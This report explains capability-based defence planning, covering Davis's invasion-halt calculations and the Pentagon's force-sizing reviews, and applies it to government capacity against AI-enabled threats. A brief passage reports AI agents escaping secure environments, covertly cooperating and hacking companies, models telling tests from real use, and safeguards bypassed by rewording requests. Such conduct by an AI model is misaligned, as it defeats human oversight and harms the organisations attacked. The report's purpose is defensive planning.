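# Capability-based planning against AI-enabled threats: how governments can size biosecurity, cyber defence and incident response

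## What capability-based planning is and why it might apply to AI

Capability-based planning is a method that defence ministries use to decide what their forces must be able to do, how well and in what quantity, when nobody knows which war they will have to fight. Civil governments now face a similar decision about harm that artificial intelligence makes easier to cause or larger. A finance ministry has to divide a fixed sum for protection among sites that watch for new diseases, analysts who find and repair software flaws, and staff who run the response when something goes wrong. A fire service could base such a decision on its call records, but there are no records of an AI-assisted epidemic and only a very short record of AI agents breaking into companies.

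### The planners' vocabulary

A town fire service, with invented figures, can illustrate the main terms. A *capability* is the ability to achieve a stated result under stated conditions, such as getting a crew and water to a house fire within ten minutes of a call, at night and in snow. *Capacity* is how much of that capability exists, such as four crews on shift with water for six hours. The *scenario set* is the imagined events the service tests its plan against, such as a house fire, a fire in a tower block and an overturned tanker on the motorway. A *requirement* is an official statement of what the service must achieve, how well, how fast and in what quantity. For example, the town council might require two engines to reach any house fire within ten minutes on nine calls out of ten. If existing and planned engines will manage that on only seven calls out of ten, the difference is a *capability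 gap*.

*Concurrency* is the number of emergencies that the service must handle at the same time. A town that has planned for one tower fire a night is not prepared for two. *Lead time* is the time between deciding to build a capacity and having it ready. If the council votes for a new crew in January and the crew takes eighteen months to recruit and train, it will not be ready the following winter. A service can reduce both problems with *surge capacity*, which is extra people or supplies that it calls on only in an emergency, such as retired firefighters who have agreed to come back for a disaster.

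Governments word the first of these definitions differently. *Defense Governance and Management* (Taliaferro, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, compares the versions used by Colombia, Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain. All of them mention the means to do a task, the physical and time constraints on doing it, and a standard of performance. Colombia's defence ministry also lists what a capability consists of: doctrine, organisation, equipment, personnel and infrastructure. Under Colombia's definition, a warehouse full of ventilators is not a capability if no nurses are trained to run them.

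### Planning against a named enemy

The older way to size a force is threat-based planning. Planners pick one or two enemies, write down what forces each has and how the war would begin, and work out what it would take to win at an acceptable risk. Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019) give Korea as an example in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*. North Korea has large special operations forces, so the United States and South Korea need guards for bases and ports, coastal surveillance, and air defences that can stop troops arriving by air. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was the main enemy, and American planners treated smaller wars as "lesser and included" cases, which they assumed a force built for the big war could also handle.

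This approach ties spending to what an actual opponent possesses and gives a minister an argument that a legislature will understand. Its weakness is the assumption that forces sized for the main threat can also handle lesser cases. By the end of the 1990s the Pentagon was optimising its forces for two regional wars, one in Northeast Asia and one in Southwest Asia, but a force very well prepared for two particular wars can be poorly prepared for a third that looks nothing like them.

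The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) announced a shift from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning, which would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it was or where the war would be. The department reasoned that it could not know with confidence which state or group would threaten the country decades later, but that it could anticipate the means such an opponent might use. It had largely finished the review before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld wrote in the foreword that the attacks confirmed its approach.

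Rumsfeld explained the idea to the public in a 2002 speech by comparing it to guarding a home against burglars, according to *Rumsfeld Says*, a report from the US military's news service, DVIDS. A homeowner cannot know who will break in or when, but does know that burglars pick locks, and so buys a good deadbolt. In a speech on 31 January that year (CNN, 2002), Rumsfeld also warned against treating the campaign in Afghanistan as the model for the next one. *Threats or Capabilities?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recalls the Pentagon saying that it would not "over-optimize the joint force for a limited set of threat scenarios". The Pentagon did not abandon its earlier planning entirely, since it kept its commitment to defeat aggression in two regions at overlapping times, and critics objected to the new approach for years afterwards.

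### Davis's definition, and what it rejects

The most widely cited definition of capability-based planning comes from Davis (2002), *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a monograph from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Davis defines it as planning under uncertainty for capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within a budget that forces choices. Davis puts uncertainty first because he considers it fundamental, although planners had tended to ignore it. The wide range rules out preparing for a single well-defined problem. Without the budget limit, the definition would justify preparing for anything anyone could imagine.

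Davis calls the common contrast between the two methods a red herring. His own list of scenarios for American forces opens with Iraq invading Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and North Korea invading South Korea, both clearly threat-based. He objects to the point scenario, a single story in which planners fix the enemy, the warning time, the allies and everything else in advance. Knowing which war to expect is not enough, because an army that can stop an invasion with ten days' warning may fail with two, or if its local allies are weak. Davis therefore wants planners to test a force across the *scenario space*, which is all the variations of a scenario they can create by changing its assumptions.

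A US National Research Council committee reached the same view three years later in *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005). It adopted Davis's definition of the method, noting that the US government had no official one, and thought the main problem with the older practice was its reliance on point scenarios more than its use of threats. Under that practice, the committee said, separate offices each studied a very narrow set of scenarios, using assumptions that outsiders could not see, and often did so to argue for a ship or aircraft that their service already wanted.

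### The alternatives

Mazarr and colleagues sort planning methods by where they start. Threat-based and capability-based planning both start from demand, that is, from what the force will have to do. Resource-focused planning starts from supply: planners take the existing force and the likely budget as given and look for the best changes they can make within them. The lists of advantages and drawbacks that Mazarr and colleagues draw up come down roughly to this:

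| Approach | Starting point | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | A named adversary in a specified war | Detailed study of what the opponent can do; easy to justify | Needs agreement on the adversary; other dangers drop out of sight |
| Capability-based | Results to achieve across many possible conflicts | Needs no agreement on an adversary; can expose gaps that familiar scenarios hide | Can lose touch with real dangers; hard to explain; requirements tend to grow |
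| Resource-focused | Today's forces and budget | Affordable from the outset; easy to turn into a plan | Loses sight of long-term aims; slow to adapt |

Few ministries use any of these approaches in its pure form. Planners who start from capabilities still need some idea of whom they might fight, and planners who start from threats are still limited by the budget. Mazarr and colleagues usefully treat the gap between the needs identified on the demand side and what the budget allows as a measure of the risk that a government knowingly accepts.

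Their warning about growing requirements also matters for civil uses of capability-based planning. Because a capability does not have to be tied to a particular threat, an agency can present whatever it already does as a national need. The National Research Council saw the same self-interest in planning based on point scenarios. Together, the two accounts suggest that institutions will use whichever method is in force to serve their own interests, and that capability-based planning would not by itself settle a competition for funding between a health agency and a cyber agency.

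### Which AI-enabled threats

Taliaferro and colleagues recommend threat-based planning where one or a few scenarios can describe the danger, and capability-based planning where dangers are varied and uncertain. AI-enabled threats, meaning harmful acts that AI makes easier, faster, cheaper or larger, and harm from AI agents acting outside their instructions, call for capability-based planning. The broadest survey of them is the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. On biology, they found that AI systems can give detailed laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They left open how much *uplift* AI systems provide, meaning how much using them increases a person's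 ability to do harm. Studies disagree, and materials and equipment remain hard to get. The evidence on cyber attack is firmer. Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI, although so far mostly to speed up or enlarge familiar kinds of attack. Incidents caused by AI agents have gone most quickly from a concern to something that happens. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left no clear means of regaining it. By August Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, were describing less severe but still serious incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

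Safeguards on the models will stop some of this, but not all of it. Users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because the developer cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what happens on a private machine. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Governments cannot simply restrict more, because the ability to find software flaws helps defenders repair them as well as helping attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that risk management will probably fail to prevent some incidents. Somebody then has to detect the outbreak, restore the hospital's computers or shut down the agent,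 and that work depends largely on capacity unrelated to how the developer built the model.

### What kind, and how much

Bengio and colleagues list measures for absorbing such shocks and recovering from them. The list includes early detection networks and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics for biological attacks, and isolating infected systems and restoring data from offline backups for cyber attacks. It is a sensible list of the capabilities a country needs, though they concede that evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harm is sparse, and their examples come from emergencies in which AI played no part. The list gives no quantities, so a government could adopt every item and still not know whether to pay for ten surveillance sites or two hundred.

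It is easy to confuse what kind of capability a country needs with how much of it, partly because the word "capability" can cover both. Taliaferro and colleagues point out that capability depends on the amount under consideration, so an official who says that the country "has the capability" to identify an unknown pathogen may mean one laboratory or fifty. The two questions are worth separating because they need different evidence. The kind of capability often stays the same across scenarios. Almost any deliberate epidemic, large or small, calls for laboratories that can identify the pathogen. The quantity depends on the planning assumptions. Suppose that one AI emergency keeps forty people busy around the clock. A government that plans for one emergency at a time needs forty people, and a government that plans for three at once needs 120 with the same skills, or some arrangement for sharing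 them. If training takes eighteen months and the government is likely to have only six months' warning, those people must be in post, or on a surge list, before anyone sees the emergency coming.

Mazarr and colleagues report that in American defence planning, assumptions about warning time and how many conflicts happen at once can make massive differences to the resulting force requirements, and that these assumptions often go unacknowledged. They also warn of false precision, where detailed modelling produces exact figures that rest on a guess made several steps earlier. Testing against many futures helps to expose the guess, but a force that must do well in all of them will be larger than a force built for one.

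Davis does not think analysis alone can determine how much is enough. Planners set out the full range of concerns, estimate what it would take to deal with each at different levels of confidence, and go back and forth between the quantity and the budget until both are settled. The final figure always falls between what defence planners want and what their competitors for public money would prefer. Analysis can show how the result changes with the forces available and the circumstances, as Davis does in his worked example of halting an armoured invasion. It can also help compare what the next sum of money would buy under each option, which Davis illustrates with a separate scorecard using notional scores and costs. The finance ministry with its fixed sum would therefore need to know how many days of warning another ten surveillance sites would bring, and how many more software flaws another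 fifty analysts would repair, before deciding which to pay for.

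## From scenarios to requirements: the example of halting an invasion

Defence planners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States share a procedure for getting from a government's aims to a spending plan. They start with official guidance on what the forces are for and choose scenarios that fit it. They derive capability goals from the scenarios and compare those goals with the forces they have or have ordered to find the gaps. They then look for ways to close the gaps and finish with an investment plan that the country can afford. Their joint handbook is the *Guide to Capability-Based Planning* (2004) from The Technical Cooperation Program, through which the five countries cooperate on defence research. *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005) compares their procedure with the one that the US Department of Homeland Security was then adopting for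 disasters. The US military starts with a similar assessment when identifying its needs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Capabilities-Based Assessment (CBA) User's Guide* (2009) gives practical advice on doing one.

The Canadian Forces describe the product as a prioritised list of goals, with any gaps and "affluences", meaning areas where they have more than they need. Cutting these surpluses can help pay for the gaps. A summary of the *Guide to Capability-Based Planning* also warns that planners need consistent cost estimates even for units that do not exist yet, that people and equipment become available on different timescales, and that many staff find it hard to work at such a high level of abstraction. Canada's defence research agency, DRDC (2011), called the five-nation model a "simplified and prescriptive exemplar". The model puts the steps in order, but the hard part is getting from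 a scenario to a number. Davis's monograph has a worked example of this.

### From fifteen scenarios to seven missions

Davis begins with fifteen scenarios for American forces sent abroad. Besides the invasions of Kuwait and South Korea, they include a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a "next Kosovo" in which irregular troops are killing civilians, a campaign against drug lords in Latin America, and a war between India and Pakistan in which the American role is uncertain. He calls these name-level scenarios because each is little more than a name. He thinks the list has almost no analytical use except to broaden the imagination.

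His next step is to ask what the forces would have to do in these wars that they would not learn to do anyway. It would be silly, he writes, for the Secretary of Defense to spend time urging the Air Force to be able to control the skies. What remains is seven "operational challenges" that need attention from the top:

- halting an invading army at once, or tying it down
- destroying critical mobile targets at once, such as vehicles carrying missiles with mass-casualty weapons
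- intervening in a small conflict in time to stop the killing
- destroying mass-casualty weapons with ground troops as well as long-range strikes
- destroying terrorist strongholds
- attacking or counterattacking early, without a massive build-up
- invading after a major loss of territory, against an enemy able and willing to use mass-casualty weapons.

Each of these is a mission that a future commander might receive. Davis insists on this form because it describes a result, whereas "more aircraft" or "more bandwidth" describes only a possible means of achieving one. Many of the challenges specify speed, since the same operation might not be difficult if done slowly. There is no formula for deriving the seven missions from the fifteen scenarios, and Davis accepts that another analyst might draw up a somewhat different list.

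He plans for missions instead of whole wars because the same mission can be part of many wars. He compares a mission to software that calculates the boiling point of water. Once programmers have shown that the software works across a wide range of pressures, they can use it in larger programs without testing it again in each one. He says the comparison is only approximate because military operations affect one another in ways that are sometimes subtle and crucial.

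### The parts that all have to work

In the next stage, which Davis calls mission-system analysis, planners take one mission and identify the components without which it fails. An early halt has four: the defender must get forces and supplies into place, set up effective command and surveillance, suppress or avoid the enemy's air defences, and attack the advancing army.

The level below these four lists alternatives. Forces can already be in the region, deploy when a warning comes, or deploy very fast after the war starts. Pilots can get past air defences by destroying them, by flying stealthy aircraft, or by firing from beyond their range. Davis leaves such choices open because earlier attempts to manage the armed services through targets had often specified the means in too much detail. He also arranges the components by purpose, so no branch of the diagram belongs to the Army or the Navy.

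Requiring all four components to work greatly lowers the chance of success. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all four work is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Making one component certain to work would raise that only to 73 per cent. A planner who looked only at the number of aircraft could therefore miss the component most likely to cause defeat.

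### The arithmetic of the first two days

Davis sets the goal of stopping the invaders within 100 kilometres, roughly the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so it could cover that distance in one to two and a half days.

That leaves almost no time to organise anything after the war begins. Unless the defender can slow the attacker down, for instance by bombing before the invasion starts, all the components have to work essentially from the first day. Davis concludes that the requirement should include excellent command and surveillance by that day, at least where the warning makes this physically possible. Planners can measure progress by how long it takes to get a good joint headquarters running after a warning that leaders can act on. Earlier studies suggested that much of the delay came from organisation and a lack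 of readiness for joint operations, which more aircraft would not solve. Davis says this is why the Pentagon's 2001 review ordered the creation of standing joint headquarters.

In an older example of the same form, American planners in the 1970s concluded that NATO lacked reserves to reinforce its front line in Europe, and the Pentagon set a goal of having ten US divisions ready to fight within ten days of mobilisation. To meet it, the Pentagon stored duplicate equipment in Europe so that only the troops had to fly. The Secretary of Defense could check progress towards "ten divisions in ten days" each year, although some in the system resisted the change.

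### Exploring the scenario space

To quantify the requirement for the halt mission, planners have to decide what kind of invasion they are assuming. Davis sorts the assumptions into six groups: how the war begins and who is allied with whom; each side's aims and strategy; the size of the forces; how well those forces fight; terrain and weather; and technical matters such as how fast units move. The test of success is in effect a seventh, since halting an invasion early is a different task from halting it eventually. Together these assumptions define the scenario space.

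*Exploratory analysis* means running a simple model across that space to see where a force succeeds and where it fails. Davis and Carrillo (1997), in *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"*, had already put many tens of thousands of cases through a spreadsheet. For the 2002 monograph Davis drew on a longer study, Davis, McEver and Wilson's *Measuring interdiction capabilities in the presence of anti-access strategies* (2002), and reduced dozens of detailed variables to five:

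- the attacker's average speed, *V*
- the number of armoured vehicles the defender must destroy before the attack stops, *Z*
- the delay before the defender can attack, because of air defences, *T*
- the number of vehicles each aircraft destroys per day, *k*
- the number of aircraft available on the first day.

"Aircraft" here means the equivalent of F-16 fighters, since bombers and missiles would do some of the work. A stripped-down calculation, which ignores aircraft that arrive after the war begins, shows how the variables act on one another:

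aircraft needed = *Z* ÷ [*k* × (100 ÷ *V* − *T*)]

The term 100 ÷ *V* is the number of days the army takes to cover 100 kilometres. Subtracting the delay gives the days left for attacking it. With a delay of one day and four vehicles destroyed per aircraft per day, the formula gives these results for the speeds and enemy sizes in Davis's charts:

| Enemy speed | Vehicles to destroy | Aircraft needed |
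|---|---|---|
| 35 km a day | 1,000 | 135 |
| 35 km a day | 3,000 | 404 |
| 70 km a day | 1,000 | 583 |
| 70 km a day | 3,000 | 1,750 |

In Davis's charts, twelve more aircraft arrive each day. Including them lowers the first row to about 110, close to the 100 he gives for that case.

Tripling the number of vehicles triples the number of aircraft needed. Doubling the army's speed more than quadruples it, because the army has covered 70 of its 100 kilometres before the defender attacks. If the defender can cut the delay from one day to half a day, the requirement in the third row falls from 583 aircraft to 269. With a delay of five days, which Davis also tests, no number of aircraft is enough, since even the slower army has gone 175 kilometres by then. The calculation supports his claim that the biggest issue is often what a country can use very early, more than the total size of its forces.

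A minister is unlikely to work through charts with five variables, so Davis also draws a simple map. The horizontal axis is the day American forces begin to deploy, relative to the start of the war, and the vertical axis is the size, competence and cleverness of the enemy. Even against a fairly small enemy, a ground intervention with existing forces would almost surely fail unless deployment began well before the war. A proposed fast-moving joint force would change part of that area from likely failure to possible success, given competent allies or other good luck. Davis measures the benefit by how many more situations the country could handle, which is much more informative for a minister than the kilometres saved in one standard scenario.

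The map also shows why a single "worst case" is a poor substitute. An enormous enemy army takes a long time to assemble, which gives plenty of warning, so a scenario with one is not necessarily the hardest test. Davis found that the Pentagon's standard scenarios, often described as worst-case, put heavy demands on some capabilities but made very optimistic assumptions about others. The National Research Council thought that large, complex models were unlikely to cover the scenario space, and recommended simple models for most of the work and detailed ones in a few places.

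### Comparing options by cost

Exploration can show that several purchases would help, but not which to buy. Davis uses a portfolio scorecard to choose between them. It scores each option out of ten for its value in two classes of war, for managing the force, and for reassuring allies and deterring enemies. The existing force gets five in every column. Davis weights the columns, adds them up and divides the total by the cost. All the figures are invented for illustration. The last column below, which is not in his table, divides only the improvement over the existing force by the cost.

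| Option | Weighted score | Cost ($bn) | Score ÷ cost | Improvement ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guided bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 | 23 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Extra F-22 fighter squadron | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Command and surveillance, package 1 | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Command and surveillance, package 2 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.0 |

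The top three options together cost $600 million, the same as the fighter squadron alone. A good but expensive system can rank low on such a scorecard. The ranking also depends on what the country already has. If it had no F-22s, the first squadrons might rank near the top.

Dividing each option's whole score by its cost is a mistake, because it credits the option with the five points that the existing force already earns, though here this doesn't change the ranking. If managing the force were the only thing that mattered, the guided bombs would add nothing, yet they would still come first because they are cheap. Davis explains that under this method an option that accomplishes nothing but saving money has a ratio of zero, and only dividing the improvement in score by the cost gives that result. By that measure, the headquarters and the brigades are nearly tied, so a small change in the weights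 could reverse their order.

Davis does not claim that the weights are objective, and he suggests repeating the exercise from about three points of view, such as those of an official worried about readiness today and another worried about a major war in twenty years. Some options tend to rank high from every point of view, which makes it embarrassing not to fund them. His examples are precision munitions and spare parts for transport aircraft, which were underfunded in the past because they seemed mundane or because no single part of the organisation had reason to fight for them.

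### How much is enough

Davis does not expect analysis alone to settle the quantity, so most of his examples show officials reaching a sensible stopping point. The Pentagon keeps enough parachute capability to drop a brigade, but not a division, because planners had trouble finding circumstances that called for a larger drop and the extra capability would be very expensive. Its judgment that two amphibious brigades were sufficient depended heavily on the assumption that it should be able to handle simultaneous demands to the east and west of the United States.

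Davis rejects the alternative of multiplying the probability of each war by the damage it would do and spending accordingly. Some wars are unlikely precisely because the United States has the forces to fight them, so cutting those forces because the probability is low might raise it. This objection is sound where an opponent watches what the defender builds and can be deterred, but it does not apply to a natural epidemic or to an AI agent that goes wrong without anyone intending it.

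Davis does accept using probability to set goals. Planners cannot assure success, he writes in the RAND monograph, so they should aim for the highest likelihood of it that circumstances allow. Army commanders learn that attacking a prepared defence with three times its strength gives roughly even odds, and that they need about six times its strength for a high chance of winning with small losses. By that rule of thumb, the greater confidence requires twice the force. A requirement that omits the level of confidence therefore only partly determines how much capability is needed.

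### Where judgment enters

People make choices at every stage of the example. Somebody picks the seven missions and draws the line at 100 kilometres, which Davis calls arguable. Moving the line to 150 kilometres would cut the first row of the aircraft table from 135 to 76. The National Research Council wanted senior leaders to make such judgments openly and early, including where they would accept more risk. It criticised the older practice, in which lower-level officials typically made these judgments, often spending heavily to reduce some risks while ignoring others.

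More formal analysis does not always improve the decision. Between 1979 and 1981, successive defence secretaries funded a force that could deploy rapidly to the Persian Gulf, where the United States had virtually no capability. Nobody compared this in detail with other uses of the money. If someone had, Davis recalls, opponents could have produced model results in which NATO lost a war in Europe because two or three divisions had been moved away. His office found this implausible, since NATO had the equivalent of about forty divisions and had larger problems than losing two or three.

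### When the model of the outcome is weak

More seriously, planners may not know what their own weapons will achieve. Davis, Bigelow and McEver (2000), in *Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation*, examined a long-range missile that released smaller weapons to seek out armoured vehicles. Each missile destroyed about three vehicles in detailed simulations for a 1996 study, but only a fifth to a tenth as many in simulations for a 1998 study.

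The reasons became clear only after they built a simpler model and went back through the data. In the 1996 runs the invaders crossed open ground, typically with 50 to 100 metres between vehicles. The 1998 runs had trees, and the armoured vehicles were on average 350 metres apart. The vehicles drove at 76 kilometres an hour, and the information used to aim each missile was 11 to 20 minutes old by the time the missile landed, in which time the column had moved 14 to 25 kilometres. Timing was vital against a scattered column but hardly mattered against a dense one. Effectiveness varied about a hundredfold across the conditions they examined.

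Davis's halt charts assume that each aircraft destroys either four or eight vehicles per day. He can defend this narrow range because the study behind the charts covered the Persian Gulf deserts, and he notes that the relevant variables would change somewhat in Korea. But if the true figure were a fifth of the lower value, the requirement in the first row would rise from 135 aircraft to 673. Exploratory analysis protects planners only against the uncertainties they think to vary, and only over the range they think plausible.

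The level of losses at which an army gives up is also uncertain. Davis's figure of 1,000 vehicles represents half of a determined two-division force, or a fifth of a poorly motivated five-division one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Hit, Win* describes an analysis that assumed each unit would keep advancing until it had lost about 70 per cent of its armoured vehicles. For five divisions, that assumption about morale would mean destroying 3,500 vehicles, which would raise the number of aircraft needed from 135 to 471 with the same weapons.

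Historical cases are of limited help in judging Davis's charts, which show what aircraft and missiles could do alone. Nowland, examining the US Air Force's plans for halting armies from the air, points out that Israeli aircraft helped stop a Syrian assault on the Golan Heights, but only alongside the Israeli army. In February 1991, American air and ground forces failed to stop several Iraqi Republican Guard divisions from escaping Kuwait.

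### Why an invading army is an easy case

Despite these weaknesses, the method suits halting an invasion unusually well. Planners know the speed of armoured vehicles within a factor of two or three, geography suggests where to stop them, and anyone can measure success afterwards as a distance. Even here, Davis has to assume the army's average speed, because nobody could credibly calculate how much bombing would slow it.

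Most of the work that planners presented in the method's early years dealt with familiar problems like this one. The Military Operations Research Society's *Capabilities Based Planning* (2005) reports on an October 2004 workshop of more than 230 analysts and officials. They found no accepted models for the threats that the Pentagon called irregular (such as insurgency), catastrophic (such as weapons of mass destruction) and disruptive (such as surprise uses of new technology). They also lacked agreed measures of risk.

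Requirements can be harder to calculate for an epidemic. An army advancing at 100 kilometres a day gets two and a half times as far before the defender responds as one advancing at 40. Suppose a disease spreads unchecked for thirty days, and planners know only that cases double every three to five days. Cases grow 64-fold at the slower rate and 1,024-fold at the faster one, a sixteenfold difference, even though the range of doubling times is proportionally narrower than the range of army speeds. Officials also can't use a map to decide where to stop the disease, so they have to choose how many infections they are prepared to accept before they can work out how many laboratories or hospital beds they need.

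Responsibility is also clearer in military planning. Caudle notes that defence planners work mainly for a commander who must carry out a specific mission. DRDC found that planning for public safety has to respect the separate mandates, attitudes to risk and decision cycles of many organisations. A hospital, a police force and a software company may all have to act in the same emergency, with no common superior to assign each its part of the response.

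## How the Pentagon tried to size its forces

Davis worked out what a single mission requires, but the Pentagon has to size all its forces together while the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each defend their own plans. Since 1997 it has tried to do this in a series of large reviews. Most of the public evidence about these efforts comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO checks whether officials did the analysis their decisions needed, but its audits don't establish whether the resulting forces were the right size or kind.

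### The 1997 review

In 1995 an expert commission proposed that each new administration re-examine strategy and forces together, and Congress then required the first Quadrennial Defense Review. Planners tested the forces in three ways, according to GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (1998). They modelled two overlapping wars set in 2006, one in Korea and one in Southwest Asia. In a series of war games called Dynamic Commitment, participants assigned units to smaller operations such as evacuations and disaster relief. Planners also modelled a war in 2014 against an invented regional great power.

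The Pentagon concluded that it needed forces very similar to those it had chosen in its previous study, the Bottom-Up Review of 1993:

| Forces | 1993 review | 1997 review |
|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 10 | 10 |
| Aircraft carriers (active and reserve) | 12 | 12 |
| Attack submarines | 45–55 | 50 |
| Surface warships | 127 | 116 |
| Active Air Force fighter wings | 13 | just over 12 |
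| Bombers | up to 184 | 187 |
| Marine expeditionary forces | 3 | 3 |

The similarity alone proves little, since the 1993 force may have been about right. GAO complained that planners had hardly looked at anything else. They tested forces of a different size only in the model of two wars, and there they tried only equal cuts of 10, 20 and 30 per cent to every service. A 10 per cent cut meant losing one Army division, two fighter wings and one carrier group. Nobody modelled a force with fewer ships and more aircraft, or one with cuts only to ground troops. Equal cuts can show whether the whole force is too large, but Congress had asked which force best suited the strategy, and that depends on the mix of units.

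Officials gave GAO two reasons. Their models were too crude to register some changes, and they did not expect the services to agree on targeted changes in the time available. The panels doing the work received their final guidance in mid-January, and the review ended in May.

The Pentagon studied new equipment in a similarly divided way. Seventeen task forces each took one group of systems, such as ships or tactical aircraft, and looked for ways to raise or lower its budget by up to 10 per cent. Close air support, which means attacking enemy troops near friendly ones, uses systems from several of these groups, but nobody assessed that mission as a whole. Meanwhile, other panels studied the size of the force largely separately, so planners could not easily ask whether better weapons would allow a smaller force.

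In some respects the review was more rigorous than its predecessor. Planners tested shorter warning times and enemy use of chemical weapons, and considered small operations as well as large wars. However, the Joint Staff, the military headquarters that sponsored the Dynamic Commitment games, never summarised the games' results.

### The 2006 review

The Pentagon had adopted capability-based planning by 2006, and its instructions for that year's review called for it. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2007) praised how leaders ran the review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs led a group that met several times a week for most of the review, and other departments and allied governments took part. But the Pentagon did not compare alternative forces in an integrated way. It studied tactical aircraft and ground forces separately and did not combine the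 results. The study of ground forces did not consider enlarging them.

For the force as a whole, officials relied mainly on a Joint Staff study called Operational Availability 06. It compared the units planned for 2012 with the demands of a group of scenarios and found shortages. Finding shortages is only the first half of capability-based planning. The Joint Staff did not test different numbers or mixes of units against the same scenarios, or recommend giving up one capability to pay for another.

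The treatment of personnel had the clearest consequences. The study team took the existing size of the forces as given and looked for better ways to use them, and the Pentagon concluded that the size was appropriate. Within a year it announced plans for another 92,000 soldiers and marines, an increase of about 14 per cent over the size the review had set for the Army and Marine Corps. The review had also cut active Army combat brigades from 43 to 42, and a year later the Pentagon approved 48. The Iraq war made some revision understandable, though it was already nearly three years old when the review ended. GAO could not find the analysis behind the larger figure either.

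GAO blamed management for much of this. No person or office had overall responsibility for capability-based planning, and the department had no comprehensive written guidance on how to do it. Several teams judged risk mainly by professional opinion because officials had struggled to develop measures for it. The Pentagon agreed that it had not compared alternatives comprehensively, but said it had assessed requirements within each capability area and was working on better analysis.

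### How many wars at once

Operational Availability 06 also shows how much the forces needed depend on how many operations happen at once. In its first run, the Joint Staff assumed two overlapping conventional campaigns and 23 smaller operations over seven years. The planned naval forces could meet the demand, but air, ground and special operations forces had some shortages. Senior officials then asked for a second run that reflected the pace of operations in Iraq. With that Iraq-like load, the same planned force could handle only one conventional campaign and 11 of the 23 smaller operations.

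Concurrency, the number of wars a force must be able to fight at once, probably affects its size more than any other assumption, though warning time matters almost as much. A faster enemy raises the number of aircraft needed to halt one invasion, while a second war requires more aircraft, troops, ships, headquarters and hospitals.

Long operations require still more units, because units have to take turns. If an operation keeps ten brigades in the field, and each spends two years at home for every year away, the army needs thirty. The Joint Staff assumed that a reserve unit could deploy at most once in six years, so keeping one in the field continuously with year-long deployments would take six. In its 2006 report, the Pentagon said that continuing operations, and the rotation and support they require, would be "the main determinant for sizing U.S. forces".

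The size of the force also depends on when the emergencies start. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two wars needs 300 transport aircraft in its first month and 100 in every later month. If both wars start together, the country needs 600 aircraft. If they start a month apart, it needs 400, provided that 200 can leave the first war for the second. Planners need enough forces to meet the highest total demand at any one time, so they have to decide how far apart the emergencies begin and what can move between them. The 2006 study assumed that units from one service could not stand in for units from another, although the Pentagon was increasingly reassigning and retraining people to meet demands in Iraq and Afghanistan. If such substitution works, the study's assumption made the shortages look larger than they were.

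The number of wars to plan for is largely a strategic judgment. The usual argument for two is that a country able to fight only one invites a second opponent to attack while it is busy. This argument applies only if an opponent is waiting for such an opportunity, so governments planning for concurrent AI incidents could rely on it only for incidents that someone starts deliberately.

In its next review, the Pentagon broadened its assumptions to three sets of scenarios, each with several overlapping operations in different regions, according to GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2010). The operations included defending the homeland, helping civil authorities after a catastrophe, stabilising a country, defeating regional aggressors and fighting a medium-sized insurgency. This was closer than a fixed pair of wars to what Davis had recommended, because a force that can handle three different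 combinations depends less on any one guess being right.

Outsiders had little means of checking the result. GAO examined only whether the Pentagon's report and a supplement for Congress covered 17 items required by law. The Pentagon addressed six fully and seven in part, and did not directly address the other four. One of those four was the extent to which forces would have to shift between regions if wars overlapped. The supplement mentioned moving forces to manage shortages but gave no quantities. The Pentagon also left out some of its assumptions about warning times and rotation, so a reader could not change those assumptions and recalculate the size of the force. GAO did not evaluate the Pentagon's method, so the broader set of scenarios is no evidence that the Pentagon chose a better-sized force.

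### Looking for a common starting point

Between these reviews the services kept doing their own analysis, and in the 1990s each had used its own assumptions, the practice the National Research Council criticised. Officials told GAO that this frustrated Rumsfeld, who had no objective way to decide between a Navy proposal for more ships and an Air Force proposal for more fighters. In 2002 the Pentagon therefore set up Support for Strategic Analysis, a process in which everyone would start from the same description of a threat, study different ways of meeting it, and give senior leaders comparable results.

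For each threat, the Pentagon's policy office wrote a scenario with the main assumptions. The Joint Staff then described how American forces would fight and what major units they would use. Finally, CAPE, the office that checks costs and programmes, estimated the numbers and types of units and set them out in a document called the Detailed View. These documents were only a starting point, and the services were supposed to vary the forces and assumptions in their own studies.

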